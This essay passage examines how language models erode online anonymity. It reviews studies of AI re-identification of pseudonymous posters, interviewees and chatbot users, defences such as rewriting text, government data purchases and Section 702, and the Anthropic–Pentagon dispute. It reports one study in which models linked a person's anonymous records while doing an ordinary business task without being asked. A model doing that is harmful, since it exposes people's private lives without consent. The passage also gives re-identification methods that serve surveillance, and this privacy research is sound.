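The researchers were more pessimistic about privacy. They added 5,000 Reddit users with no match to the 5,000 who had one, and calculated how the attack would perform as matches became rarer. They estimated that even if only one user in 10,000 had a match, the attack could find at least 9% of the users with matches at 90% precision. It would do this with a threshold so high that it missed most matches but rarely guessed wrong.

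A test on 5,000 users without a match is too small to confirm that the attack almost never names the wrong person. If one in 10,000 accounts has a match, a million accounts include 100 that do. The estimate implies that the attack would find 9 of these and make only one wrong guess among the other 999,900. To produce that estimate, it must have made no wrong guesses on the 5,000 users. But an attack that wrongly named one user in 5,000 would still have more than a one-in-three chance of making no errors in a test that size, and on a million accounts it would give about 200 wrong names alongside the 9 right ones. The estimate may still be correct, but the experiment can't rule out a much higher error rate.

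The protection this gives depends on who is looking. A list that is half wrong should be useless to an employer deciding whom to sack, though a careless employer might still sack people who had posted nothing. The same list is a good start for an agency that can subpoena records, because it narrows 100,000 people to about 900, whom investigators can check by ordinary means.

### Interviews, prompts and search histories

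People expect research interviews and chatbot conversations, as well as forum posts, to stay separate from their names. Researchers remove names from interviews before publishing them, and many people type things into a chatbot that they would not post anywhere.

In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) built a test with known answers, using 822 people who had invited questions about their lives on a Reddit forum and linked to their own websites. For each person, a model wrote an interview about using AI at work, drawing on facts from the website but only hinting at the most identifying ones. The researchers then removed names and other direct identifiers. Thirty people who tried to tell these interviews from real ones did no better than chance.

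Wen and Li tried 15 combinations of models and settings, and the best five named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of the interviews. The hard part was finding the right web page. Once a page naming the person turned up in the search results, the models identified them 91% of the time. Three models could name 15% to 28% of the people without searching, using only what they had learned in training. All three are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so an AI company's safeguards would not stop someone from using them this way.

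The models' confidence ratings were a good guide to which names were correct. In six of the set-ups, 18% to 45% of all the names offered were correct, compared with 89% to 97% of those the model rated as high confidence.

The 822 people were unusually easy to find because they had websites and had sought attention. Wen and Li also tried 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published with identifying details removed, and could verify a match for only 43 (3.4%). They had no list of correct answers, so the true figure may be higher, but this result is probably closer to the risk an ordinary office worker faces from a single interview. Scientists are easier to identify because their interviews can be matched to their published papers. Lermen and colleagues judged that their agent correctly identified 9 of the 33 scientists in the same collection who had described past research.

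Chatbot prompts raise a similar problem. Some services relay a user's prompts to an AI company without the user's name or network address, much as remailers relayed email. The company still reads the prompts, and may have years of earlier conversations from the same person's ordinary account. Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026), in *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, tested whether the company could link the anonymous prompts to that account by comparing embeddings of new and old conversations.

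Among about 30 programmers who used coding assistants, the attack correctly linked at least one anonymous conversation for 50% to 75% of them. Among 500 to 1,500 users of a general chatbot, it correctly linked at least one for at most about 10%. The researchers set the threshold so that the attack also wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier conversations on file.

That error rate makes the result for general chat fairly weak. If half of a relay's users were old customers of the AI company and half were strangers, the company would get about as many wrong matches as right ones. Programmers are easier to recognise, probably because they keep returning to the same project. The sample of programmers was small, but a relay can't be relied on to hide someone who uses it for work on a distinctive project.

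Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, revisited the old cases to see how much expertise an attacker still needs. They repeated the Netflix attack on pools of 1,000 customers, giving AI agents only a plain description of the task. Given only two slightly inaccurate ratings, OpenAI's GPT-5 found the right customer 79.2% of the time, compared with 56.0% for the original method and 53.3% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5. With eight ratings, all three were nearly perfect.

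The researchers also used search histories that the internet company AOL released in 2006 without users' names. They chose 40 histories that were rich in clues, and an agent with web access identified 10 people whom the researchers could confirm from public records. Anyone who makes such a match also learns what that person searched for about their health, debts or family.

Ko and colleagues then tested whether a model would identify people without being asked. They gave it two small tables and an ordinary business question, such as whether customers who write reviews also spend more. One person appeared in both tables, under a customer number in one and anonymously in the other. Claude 4.5 connected that person's records in 70% to 80% of cases, and GPT-5 in up to 25%. Each table had only ten rows and the researchers had planted distinctive details, so real data would produce fewer links.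 But a company could still identify its anonymous reviewers without anyone deciding to. An instruction to respect privacy cut Claude's rate from 77% to 7% and barely reduced how often it finished the task.

### Recognising style and matching facts

Lermen's method relies mainly on what people say about themselves. But someone who never mentions their job, town or hobbies could still be recognisable from their writing style.

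In The Argument's *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes pasting 125 words of an unpublished draft about a television comedy into Claude Opus 4.7, without web search or stored information about the user. The model named Piper as the most likely author. It did the same with a pupil's progress report, an unpublished film review and a college application essay from 15 years earlier. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini mostly guessed other writers.

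The model could not identify Piper's friends who had published little under their own names. It sometimes named a mutual friend instead, which suggests that friends pick up one another's writing habits.

The models' explanations for their guesses were often nonsense, so they don't help determine whether style or subject matter was responsible. One reader of the article suggested that Claude might have learned that Piper likes to set this kind of test and might therefore guess Piper too readily. Another reader at first got other names, then noticed that they came from a list of favourite writers in their saved settings. After they deleted the list, the model named Piper every time.

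Members of a web forum who tested whether Claude could identify them from their own writing had mixed results. Claude recognised one of them from an unpublished story that did not resemble their public fiction. Another got four right answers and four wrong ones, and thought Claude had inferred the right ones from the topic. Claude recognised a third from a long extract of an essay but not from a much shorter one. All of them write a lot online, and people are probably more eager to report a surprising success than a failure.

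In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text, with no web access and no list of candidates, and asked who wrote it. Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. The conference had never published the reviews, so the model could not have seen them with a name attached. It also identified the username behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users, though a username may not reveal who owns the account.

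These results depend heavily on how much of a person's writing was in the model's training data. Claude Opus 5.5 correctly identified the writer for 92% of stories by people it described as very familiar, but for fewer than 2% of texts by people it described as completely unfamiliar. Most people are probably still in the unfamiliar group, at least under their own names. This gives them a new kind of practical obscurity, which lasts only until a model trains on more of their writing.

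Even the conference reviews do not settle whether style or content matters more, since a reviewer's favourite topics and complaints could be as distinctive as their sentences. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (Gloire and Mitra, 2026) comes closer to isolating content. The study gave an older model only the title and abstract of a scientific paper and the names of five possible authors, all experts in the same area. The model picked the right one 42% of the time. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time, which is a fairer comparison than the 11% that human researchers managed. When the wrong candidates came from unrelated fields, the model kept the real author on its shortlist 84% of the time, up from 62%, which suggests that it was mainly matching subjects.

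### What a writer can do about it

These attacks use only text that people chose to write, so defences have to work on the text itself. Because the attacks do not break encryption or trace network connections, the cryptographic half of the fourth premise still holds. Trade is also less exposed than speech, since a payment in Chaum's digital cash contains no prose.

The standard precaution is to mask names, places and dates. Wen and Li tested this and several stronger methods on 143 interviews whose participants at least one of their set-ups had already identified.

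| Change to the interview | Characters changed | Average share identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask names and similar details | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them, then paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Remove passages that a trained model flags as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

Masking helped a little, but at least one model still identified the speaker in 85.3% of the masked interviews. Masking software looks for names, but the clues were in ordinary phrases, such as a description of someone's role together with a project and its length. False details worked better, although some models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. False details also make an interview useless for anyone who wants to learn from it.

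*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li and Li, 2026) describes a method for keeping more of a text's value, in which a model masks the risky parts and then rebuilds the text around them. It preserved somewhat more of the useful content than an earlier AI method that gave similar privacy. The method is sensible for an institution that publishes interviews, but less useful to someone arguing on a forum, who would have to run every comment through it.

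Telling the model to protect privacy cut the average share identified to 21.6%, a larger drop than any change to the text produced. But an attacker writes the model's instructions, so this protects people only from accidental identification, as in the experiment with the business tables. It doesn't always prevent that either, since in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search.

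Writers can make themselves harder to identify by disguising their style. Wang and colleagues asked volunteers to write a short essay in their normal style, in a deliberately different style, or in imitation of the novelist Cormac McCarthy. A standard program then chose each essay's author from ten candidates. It was right for 37% of the normal essays, 22% of the imitations and 14% of the deliberately different ones. Translating the normal essays into Japanese and back reduced its accuracy to 24%.

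These are useful gains for little effort, but the volunteers wrote in 2019 and the program counted a few hundred features of style, whereas a modern model can also use what the essay says. Desai and colleagues found that rewriting a text with AI only partly hides the author from current models. An online rewriting service also receives the original text, so software that runs on the writer's own computer is safer for anyone with a serious reason to hide.

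Rewriting also has to work every time. Pham and colleagues found that it barely reduced their success in linking chatbot users, because one conversation that slips through is enough to identify its author. The same applies to an account with hundreds of posts. Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026), in *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, cite a Reddit experiment in which the right author was among the attacker's top eight guesses 2% of the time after one comment and 93% of the time after 16. If a program rewrites each comment separately, writing habits that survive in all of them still connect the account's comments. Ma and colleagues instead chose the rewrites together, so that an account's posts resembled one another less and other people's posts more. This made accounts harder to link, but the posts were no longer really in the writer's own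 words.

Posting less is the simplest defence, and it works against fact-matching too. Lermen and colleagues tried to match people's comments across film forums. At 90% precision, they matched 3.1% of people who had mentioned one film in both places and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Deleting old posts is less effective because it doesn't remove what models have already learned from them. Platforms can limit bulk downloads of users' posts to make large-scale matching harder for outsiders, but archives of Reddit comments already circulate freely.

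A writer could also abandon each pseudonym after a few posts and start another. This leaves an attacker little evidence, but readers have no reason to trust the writer. Pr0duct Cypher earned a good reputation on the cypherpunk list by posting there for long enough that people knew what to expect. Today those posts would help a model identify Pr0duct Cypher.

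## Mass surveillance that does not need a declared name

Someone who posts nothing still leaves records. A phone network has to track where their phone is, a bank records their card purchases, cameras film their car and face, and their friends' phones hold their number. None of these systems depends on people declaring a name before they speak, so a right to withhold one's name gives limited protection against them.

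Surveillance of this kind has three steps. Collection is making a record, such as the number plate of a car that passes a camera. Linking is connecting records that belong to one person, such as the plate and a phone that always travels with it. Interpretation is inferring things about the person from those records, for instance that the driver goes to a mosque on Fridays or is probably organising a strike. Withholding a name mainly makes linking harder.

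### What AI changes

AI has changed data collection least, because phones, bank cards and cameras were producing enormous amounts of data long before language models. But software that recognises faces, reads number plates and transcribes speech turns film and audio that nobody would have reviewed into searchable records. Cohn and Schneier (2026), in *25 Years of Mass Surveillance is Enough*, trace the shift from targeted wiretaps to mass collection back to the attacks of September 2001. They write that mass collection is now a routine tool of law enforcement, and that ICE uses it against people exercising their free-speech rights.

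According to Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*, older systems linked datasets through a shared identifier, such as a name or phone number. ICE used a tool of this kind from Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Language models can also link records that share no identifier, such as a pseudonymous account and a LinkedIn profile.

Identifying people from location records hardly requires AI. *Unique in the Crowd*, by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013), examined fifteen months of nameless phone records for 1.5 million people. Four points, each giving only the hour and the area around a phone mast, were enough to single out 95% of them. Anyone who had the data and remembered where and when a coworker had been on four occasions could probably find that person's movements for the whole period.

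The biggest change is in interpretation. During the Vietnam War, the US Army used some 1,500 agents to watch civil-rights, anti-war and women's groups, and it kept files on at least 100,000 Americans. That was an alarming number, but it was about one American in 2,000, and the army would have needed a vastly larger staff to cover everybody.

Suppose a social network carries 100 million posts a day, averaging 50 words each. A person who reads 250 words a minute would need about 333,000 hours to read one day's posts, which is a day's work for nearly 42,000 people. The thousand monitors whom Weibo's operator reportedly employed could have read about 2% of the posts. A language model could read them all for around $700 at ten cents per million tokens (a token is about three-quarters of a word), already an ordinary price for a small model in 2025.

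An analyst can also ask a model questions that no keyword search could answer, such as who in a dataset holds "unAmerican" views or who is likely to join a protest against ICE. Just Security gives both examples and cites studies in which models inferred people's politics from text that did not mention politics. An analyst can therefore get a list of suspects from the model without suspecting anyone beforehand.

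Some of the people on the list will be there by mistake. If a model wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, it would flag 300,000 people in a population of 300 million. Newer models make fewer mistakes, but no model can be right about who is "unAmerican", because the question has no correct answer. Analysts may also act on doubtful flags, since they could expect more blame for ignoring a correct flag than for following a wrong one. A flagged person might face extra questions at the border or a watch-list entry that is almost impossible to challenge.

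### Buying records without a warrant

In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand over seven days of a customer's location history. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), the Court extended this reasoning to shorter periods, because even a brief record could show a visit to a psychiatrist or a political rally.

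Federal agencies often avoid the warrant requirement by buying location data. Many phone apps collect their users' locations and sell them to data brokers, who resell them. The agencies argue that the court's rulings cover only records that the government compels a company to produce, so a purchase needs no warrant, court order or subpoena. Location data from apps usually comes without names, but an agency can identify a phone's owner from the house where the phone is every night and the office where it is every weekday.

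Journalists and members of Congress have uncovered large government purchases of personal data. US Special Operations Command bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads worldwide. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day. The ACLU obtained documents showing that ICE had repeatedly bought phone locations and number-plate records. CBS News' *U.S. intelligence acquires "significant amount" of Americans' personal data* describes an official review, which warned that, without proper controls, purchased data could expose people's private behaviour, social connections and speech.

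There is a fair argument for letting agencies buy data, though it is stronger for data about foreign armies than for data about everyone who uses a prayer app. A hedge fund or a foreign spy service can buy much of the same data, so it seems odd to forbid only the agencies that try to catch those spies. According to The Spokesman-Review, government task forces have warned for decades that American intelligence would fall behind if it did not use open sources about adversaries. But a hedge fund, unlike a government, cannot arrest people or refuse them visas.

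The rules on government data purchases are weak. A 2024 framework for the intelligence agencies calls for extra care with sensitive data, but leaves each agency to decide whether a dataset holds a "substantial" volume of Americans' details. The House of Representatives passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act in 2024, which would have barred agencies from buying certain data they would otherwise need a warrant to get, but the Senate did not take it up. In September 2026 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence published its first report on what the intelligence agencies buy. *Where Is Federal Law Enforcement’s Data-Buying Transparency?* (Sherman, 2026) points out that federal law enforcement discloses less, although police can use the data against people more directly.

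### Searching messages collected under Section 702

The other route is Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which lets intelligence agencies require American communications companies to hand over the messages of foreigners believed to be abroad, without a separate court order for each target. The agencies select targets by phone number or email address, so they do not need to know a target's legal name. They had about 350,000 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), from the news service anoni.net.

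When an American writes to a target, the agencies collect that message too. The FBI and other agencies can then search the stored messages for a particular American without a warrant, though they would need one to demand the same messages from the person's email provider. The Record reported that past FBI searches covered a member of the House Intelligence Committee, the 2020 George Floyd protests, and defendants in the January 2021 attack on the Capitol.

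| Year | FBI searches for information about Americans |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 2,964,643 |
| 2022 | 119,383 |
| 2023 | 57,094 |
| 2024 | 5,518 |
| 2025 | 7,413 |

The figures from 2022 onwards come from the government's *FISA Section 702 By The Numbers*. Searches have fallen since 2021, but less dramatically than it looks, because, according to the government, about 1.9 million of the 2021 searches were for possible victims of foreign hackers. In 2024 Congress also wrote the FBI's internal approval procedures into law. Only about 28% of the searches in 2025 returned anything collected under Section 702.

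Section 702 lapsed on 12 June 2026, when Congress failed to renew it, but collection did not stop. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which supervises the programme in secret, had reportedly approved it for another year in March. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) explains that companies must still obey existing orders until they expire. The agencies can therefore continue collecting until 17 March 2027. After that, they would generally need a court order for each target, with evidence that the target is a foreign power or its agent.

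By early December, Congress had not restored the law. Its supporters want to do so before the new Congress takes office in January, perhaps by attaching it to the annual defence bill. According to *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026), the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees support renewal, while Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, opposes it unless it includes major reforms. Critics most want a warrant requirement for searches about Americans.

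Over three-fifths of the president's daily intelligence briefing draws on the programme, according to a government figure that Michigan Public (2026) reported. That is a strong reason to keep collecting foreigners' messages, but a weaker reason to search for Americans without a warrant. The government's privacy watchdog wrote in 2023 that agencies had not shown these searches to be nearly as valuable as the programme as a whole. *Security Without a Blank Check* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) notes that the main warrant bill has exceptions for emergencies. In 2025 a federal district court went further than Congress and held that such searches require a warrant, comparing them to police looking inside a lawfully seized phone, although the intelligence court takes a different view.

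A warrant rule may protect Americans less as agencies use more AI. Patel (2026), in *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, argues that language models erode the existing safeguards. This could happen, for example, through questions that name no one, because the rules and statistics count searches that use an American's name, number or address. If an analyst asked a model to summarise everyone who had discussed a protest with any target, the answer could describe several Americans without anyone having searched for them. Unless Congress covers such questions, the number of counted searches could keep falling while the FBI learned more. A warrant rule would cover only Americans, so people outside the United States would gain nothing from it.

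### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

Early in 2026, the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, came into conflict with Anthropic over uses like these. The department had been using Anthropic's Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed the department to put "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts, and on 24 February he gave Anthropic three days to agree. Anthropic refused. On 3 March Hegseth declared its products a supply-chain risk, and the department began removing them.

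The Pentagon gave several reasons for opposing the clause. Its spokesperson, Sean Parnell, said that it had "no interest in using AI to conduct mass surveillance of Americans" and that this was illegal anyway, as Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict* reported. That would make the clause unnecessary. Another objection was that the clause gave a company a say in military operations. Joel Thayer made this argument in America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, saying that a supplier cannot embed itself in military systems and keep "a private veto over lawful operations". The department also worried about reliability. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad, a senior official wrote that this raised doubts about whether the company might make its software stop working.

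Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the law was the problem. Under current law, he wrote, the government can buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can assemble these scattered records into a picture of anyone's life "automatically and at massive scale".

Both sides could be sincere, because they were using different definitions. According to a *New York Times* story summarised by EPIC, a privacy group, the department wanted to use Claude to analyse bulk commercial data on Americans, such as their locations and web browsing. An official who does not count purchased data as surveillance can promise never to conduct mass surveillance and still analyse all of it. Anthropic's position also had a gap, since it reportedly agreed to let the National Security Agency use Claude on material collected under the foreign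 intelligence law, which includes some Americans' private messages. The distinction is defensible because a court supervises that programme but not the purchases, though this may not reassure an American whose emails are in the database.

Anthropic sued and has won one case and lost another. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin ruled in California that the government had illegally punished the company for criticising it (Huamani, 2026, *Judge: Pentagon punished Anthropic for ‘arrogance’*). On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a different law. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority's view that the law "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting, thought the law covered deceptive sabotage, not a supplier openly enforcing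 its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label. Neither ruling settled whether analysing purchased data counts as mass surveillance.

In May, while the cases were still going on, the Pentagon announced agreements with eight other companies to use their AI on classified networks for lawful operations. Some of them, including OpenAI, say their agreements ban mass domestic surveillance, but the effect of such a ban depends on how it defines the term. A supplier's refusal therefore gives the public little lasting protection when the customer can go to a competitor. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace said in Axios' *AI's mass surveillance problem* (2026) that neither the Pentagon nor a company should be writing these rules in a democracy. He is right, and Congress is the obvious body to write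 them. It has been considering a ban on such purchases for years.

### Monitoring speech in China

The American dispute is mostly about what agencies might do with language models. There is more direct evidence that people working for Chinese authorities already use them, or want to use them, to monitor what people say.

In *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2025), OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to edit sales material and debug code for a social media monitoring tool. According to the sales material, the tool collected posts from sites such as X, Facebook, YouTube and Reddit and looked for discussion of Chinese politics, especially calls to attend human rights protests in Western countries. The operators claimed to send their findings to Chinese embassies and intelligence agents, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The tool appeared to run on other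 companies' models, including an open-weight model from Meta.

In October 2025, OpenAI banned more accounts that seemed to have links to Chinese government bodies. One user wanted help with a proposal for a system that would compare Uyghurs' travel bookings with police records and warn the police about people it considered high-risk. Another wanted help planning a tool to scan foreign social networks for political, ethnic and religious content. Both requests were for help with planning, so they are better evidence of what officials want than of what they have.

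Charles Rollet's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine*, published by TechCrunch in March 2025, describes a system closer to use. A security researcher found an unsecured database with 133,000 examples of Chinese posts and articles, along with instructions for a language model to flag sensitive ones. Priority topics included pollution, food safety scandals, financial fraud and labour disputes. One post complained about corrupt police shaking down local business owners. Another lamented that only old people and children were left in a rural town, a complaint that a list of banned words would probably miss. Nobody has established who built the system or whether it worked, but the instructions described the task as "public opinion work", a term that usually refers to censorship and propaganda.

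This evidence is partial, since an AI company can see only what people do with its own products, and salespeople exaggerate. Still, it points to a greater danger than Weibo's users faced in 2012. China's registration rules already link accounts to real identities, but until recently a person still had to notice a post. If a model can do that cheaply, a pseudonym protects its owner only from other readers. No company could have blocked the part of the monitoring tool that ran on Meta's model, because the tool's operators could run that model on their own computers.

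### A pseudonym with a phone, or a real name with cash

Two imaginary Americans, Ruth and Martin, criticise ICE online. Ruth posts under a pseudonym and carries an ordinary smartphone. Martin posts under his real name but uses an encrypted messaging app, pays cash and leaves his phone at home when he goes anywhere sensitive.

Ruth's neighbours and employer cannot tell that she wrote the posts unless she gives herself away or one of them uses AI to match her writing. The platform has her email address and connection records, which DHS could subpoena. She can hide her network address from the platform by connecting through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several servers, much as Chaum's mixes did.

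None of this hides the location of Ruth's phone. An agency that buys location data can see that a phone from her house went to a clinic, a union office and a demonstration. At first, nothing connects her to the posts. But if she describes three demonstrations from the middle of the crowd, an investigator can list the phones present at all three. The list may be short enough to check by hand, and her location data would then reveal who she is, however she writes.

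A person can refuse to share her location with apps or leave her phone at home, but her phone company still knows roughly where the phone is whenever it is on. *Pretty Good Phone Privacy* (Paul Schmitt and Barath Raghavan, 2021) describes a design in which a phone uses a token to show the network that its owner has paid for service, without revealing which customer she is. The tokens rely on Chaum's blind signatures, so the cypherpunk toolkit does contain a remedy, but very few people can use it until phone companies offer it.

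Martin has the opposite problem because anyone can read his opinions. An agency could give a model everything he has ever posted and ask for a summary, without linking anything. His private life is better hidden. If the FBI demands his messages, the provider can hand over only encrypted text that it cannot read. His bank sees cash withdrawals but not what he buys with the cash, so a data broker cannot sell a list of his books or donations.

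| Tool | Whom it helps | What it protects against | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudonym | Ruth | Readers and employers | Writing that AI can match, and the platform's records |
| Tor | Ruth | A platform or subpoena that would reveal her network address | Location data that apps sell |
| End-to-end encryption | Martin | Providers, thieves and searches of stored messages | Records of whom he contacts, and unencrypted backups |
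| Cash | Martin | Banks and buyers of purchase data | Cameras in shops and streets |

How well encryption protects Martin's messages also depends on the people he writes to. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* notes that Apple lists photos, emails and device backups in its cloud among the things an order under the foreign intelligence law can cover. If a friend backs up their messages to a cloud service that holds the keys, the service can hand over both sides of the conversation. Ruth has a similar problem when friends let apps copy their address books, which may list her number next to her full name.

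Ruth's choice is better if the main danger is that her boss or a stranger with a grudge will punish her for an opinion. Martin's is better if he needs to protect the people he works with, such as immigrants who tell him about raids. A journalist's source would need both sets of precautions. A right to withhold one's name would help Ruth a lot but Martin hardly at all, because he has already given his. Neither has a good defence against citywide facial recognition cameras.

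### Legal limits or less data

Ruth and Martin took sensible precautions but are still fairly easy to track. Many privacy lawyers conclude that limits on what governments and companies may collect and do matter more than anonymity. A law that bars agencies from buying location data protects people who have never heard of Tor, and covers records that no one can avoid creating. It can also make an exception for a kidnapping, which encryption cannot. Limits sometimes change behaviour, as the fall in FBI searches suggests. Bloch-Wehba (2026), in *Reinvention Blueprint No. 3*, wants Congress to widen the Privacy Act of 1974, which restricts how federal agencies use personal records, and to add independent oversight.

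Cypherpunks reply that a government can repeal its own limits, but nobody can search data that does not exist. They can point to several recent American examples. Congress ended the bulk collection of phone records that Edward Snowden exposed in 2013, but agencies then bought records that were often more revealing. The watchdog whose 2023 report criticised warrantless searches can no longer issue such reports. President Biden's 2024 safeguards for AI in national security lasted less than two years. President Trump rescinded them on 5 June 2026, and the policy that replaced them requires AI to respect civil liberties without explaining how. When Section 702 was about to lapse, two senators urged the administration to draft an executive order, if necessary, to fill the gap.

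But a government can weaken technical protection too. In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users end-to-end encryption for most of their cloud backups, after the government reportedly demanded access to them. An agency can also store encrypted messages and wait for somebody to break the encryption, so encrypting data is safer than leaving it readable but not as safe as never collecting it. And individuals have no technical way to protect many of the records that expose Ruth. For example, only the phone company can decide to keep less location data, and it probably won't unless a law or its customers make it.

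The cypherpunk reply is therefore most persuasive as advice about which laws to pass. If Congress let agencies collect everyone's movements and only restricted how they used the records, a later Congress could remove the restrictions and open the whole archive at once. If it instead barred the collection and required phone companies to delete old records, a later Congress could still lift the ban, but agencies could only collect records from then on and could not find out who had been at a demonstration in 2026.

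## The counterargument that anonymity shelters fake influence

People defend real-name rules as a way to prevent fake influence as well as insults and threats. If nobody has to show who they are, one person or government can pose as a crowd and use AI to write the crowd's messages. Someone can accept everything the cypherpunks said about records and still worry that voters can't tell whether they are arguing with ten thousand people or one office.

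### One person posing as many

The cypherpunks heard this argument in October 1993, about a year after their list began, when L. Detweiler accused unnamed members of "pseudospoofing", or misleading people into thinking that an identity was unique when it was not. Detweiler (1993) republished the quarrel for a wider audience in *on the CYPHERPUNKS, PSEUDOSPOOFING, and POISON*. He argued that people are deeply influenced by what they take to be the majority view, so a subscriber with several plausible names could invent a majority or gang up on an opponent. He accepted openly anonymous messages, which he thought useful to whistleblowers, but wanted each member to have at most one anonymous identity and only one that looked real.

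Hughes answered that "that which can never be enforced should not be prohibited". Nick Szabo, another prominent member, suggested that a forum differs from a voting booth, and that the effort people put into writing separate, reputable posts measured support better than a count of names. Jim Miller (1993), replying to *the Joy of Pseudospoofing*, wrote that he formed opinions from the quality of a debate and ignored the number of posts. May disliked the idea of state-run registries of legal persons and preferred to tolerate the occasional oddities of pseudonyms.

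The best defence of having several names comes from a letter by Gilmore, which Detweiler (1993) forwarded to the list in *J. Gilmore on Pseudospoofing*. Gilmore wrote that people mainly use several names so that enemies cannot punish them in one part of life for something they did in another. A gay writer, for example, might use a pen name in a local gay paper to avoid being sacked by a prejudiced employer. Detweiler replied that declining to say who you are differs from lying about it. That distinction is sound, and Gilmore's example does not refute it, because the writer with a pen name is not pretending to be several writers who agree with one another.

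Detweiler was much weaker on the facts. He produced no good evidence that anyone was doing this to him. In *A short response to L. Detweiler*, Hughes (1993) said publicly that he had never posted under another name and that Finney, May and Szabo were different people. A "Jim Riverman" had also written to the list at length about the evils of pseudospoofing, and at least one member assumed that Riverman was Detweiler.

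In December, *Pseudospoofing* (Hughes, 1993) explained why such a quarrel cannot end. Someone accused of being a fake will deny it whether or not it is true. A doubter would normally ask somebody else, but one who suspects that everyone is the same person learns nothing from their denials either. This was a fair reply to Detweiler's demand for a question that would expose a fake, but the difficulty of exposing fakes is also a good reason to worry about them.

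The most practical answer was that the deceit took too much work. Another reply to *the Joy of Pseudospoofing* (1993) accepted that one person could run several identities that backed each other up, but argued that this would usually be "uneconomic". In *RISKS Digest* (1993), a newsletter about the dangers of computing, Brad Hicks imagined someone sending Congress a thousand letters from invented constituents. He wrote that software could easily post them, but doubted that anyone could write a thousand letters that all looked different. A small language model can now write a thousand 300-word letters, about 400,000 tokens, for less than a dollar.

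### What makes an account fake

An account can be anonymous, automated, coordinated or deceptive without being any of the others, though people often treat "anonymous", "bot" and "fake" as the same thing in public debate. An anonymous account hides its owner's name, and an automated account runs on software. Coordinated accounts act together by arrangement, and a deceptive account misleads readers about who is speaking or on whose behalf.

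Program Think was an anonymous Chinese blogger who, from 2009, criticised the Communist Party and taught readers how to get round censorship. In May 2021 police in Shanghai arrested a programmer, Ruan Xiaohuan, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in prison for inciting subversion. His wife only worked out that he was Program Think after his conviction, by searching the internet. He worked alone and did not deceive his readers about anything that mattered to them.

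Armstrong Williams, an American commentator, praised the Bush administration's education law under his own name, in print and on television. In January 2005 *USA Today* revealed that the Department of Education had paid him $240,000, through a public relations firm, to promote it.

| Case | Hides a name | Automated | Coordinated | Deceives readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program Think | Yes | No | No | No |
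| An account that posts each San Francisco earthquake and calls itself a robot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Reddit moderators who closed thousands of forums together in June 2023 to protest against new fees | Mostly | No | Yes, openly | No |
| Armstrong Williams | No | No | Yes, with a government department | Yes |
| A Russian network posing as a think tank and its admirers | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

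Coordinated inauthentic influence means accounts run together that hide who controls them or pass for independent people, in order to sway opinion. Its harm comes from the last column of the table, whereas a real-name rule acts on the first. Such a rule would have exposed Program Think sooner and left Williams exactly where he was. Supporters of identity rules therefore have to show that hiding names is so useful to deceivers that it is worth taking away from everyone. Their argument has four premises:

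1. Online identities are cheap, so one party can run many that look separate.
2. AI makes each of these identities convincing at almost no cost.
3. People change their views to match what others seem to think.
4. Making users prove who they are would make fake crowds much more expensive.

### Why cheap identities are a problem

In a Sybil attack, one party gains influence by running many identities that look separate. In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), John Douceur described this as a problem for computer networks with no owner. Such a network might protect a file by keeping copies on five computers, but this fails if all five belong to the same attacker.

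Douceur, who worked at Microsoft Research, proved that without a central authority, a Sybil attack, in which one attacker poses as many members of a network, is always possible except under unrealistic assumptions. Suppose each newcomer has to solve a puzzle that takes a cheap phone ten seconds. An attacker with a thousand times the phone's computing power can pass for a thousand phones. The network would also have to test everyone at the same moment, because otherwise the attacker could use the same machine to solve the puzzle for one identity after another. Letting members vouch for newcomers does not solve this, because once enough fake members are in, they can vouch for the rest.

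The proof concerns computers, but Douceur opened with a remark about people by the researcher Judith Donath, who had written that someone can have "as many electronic personas as one has time and energy to create". Hicks was also relying on the time and energy this takes.

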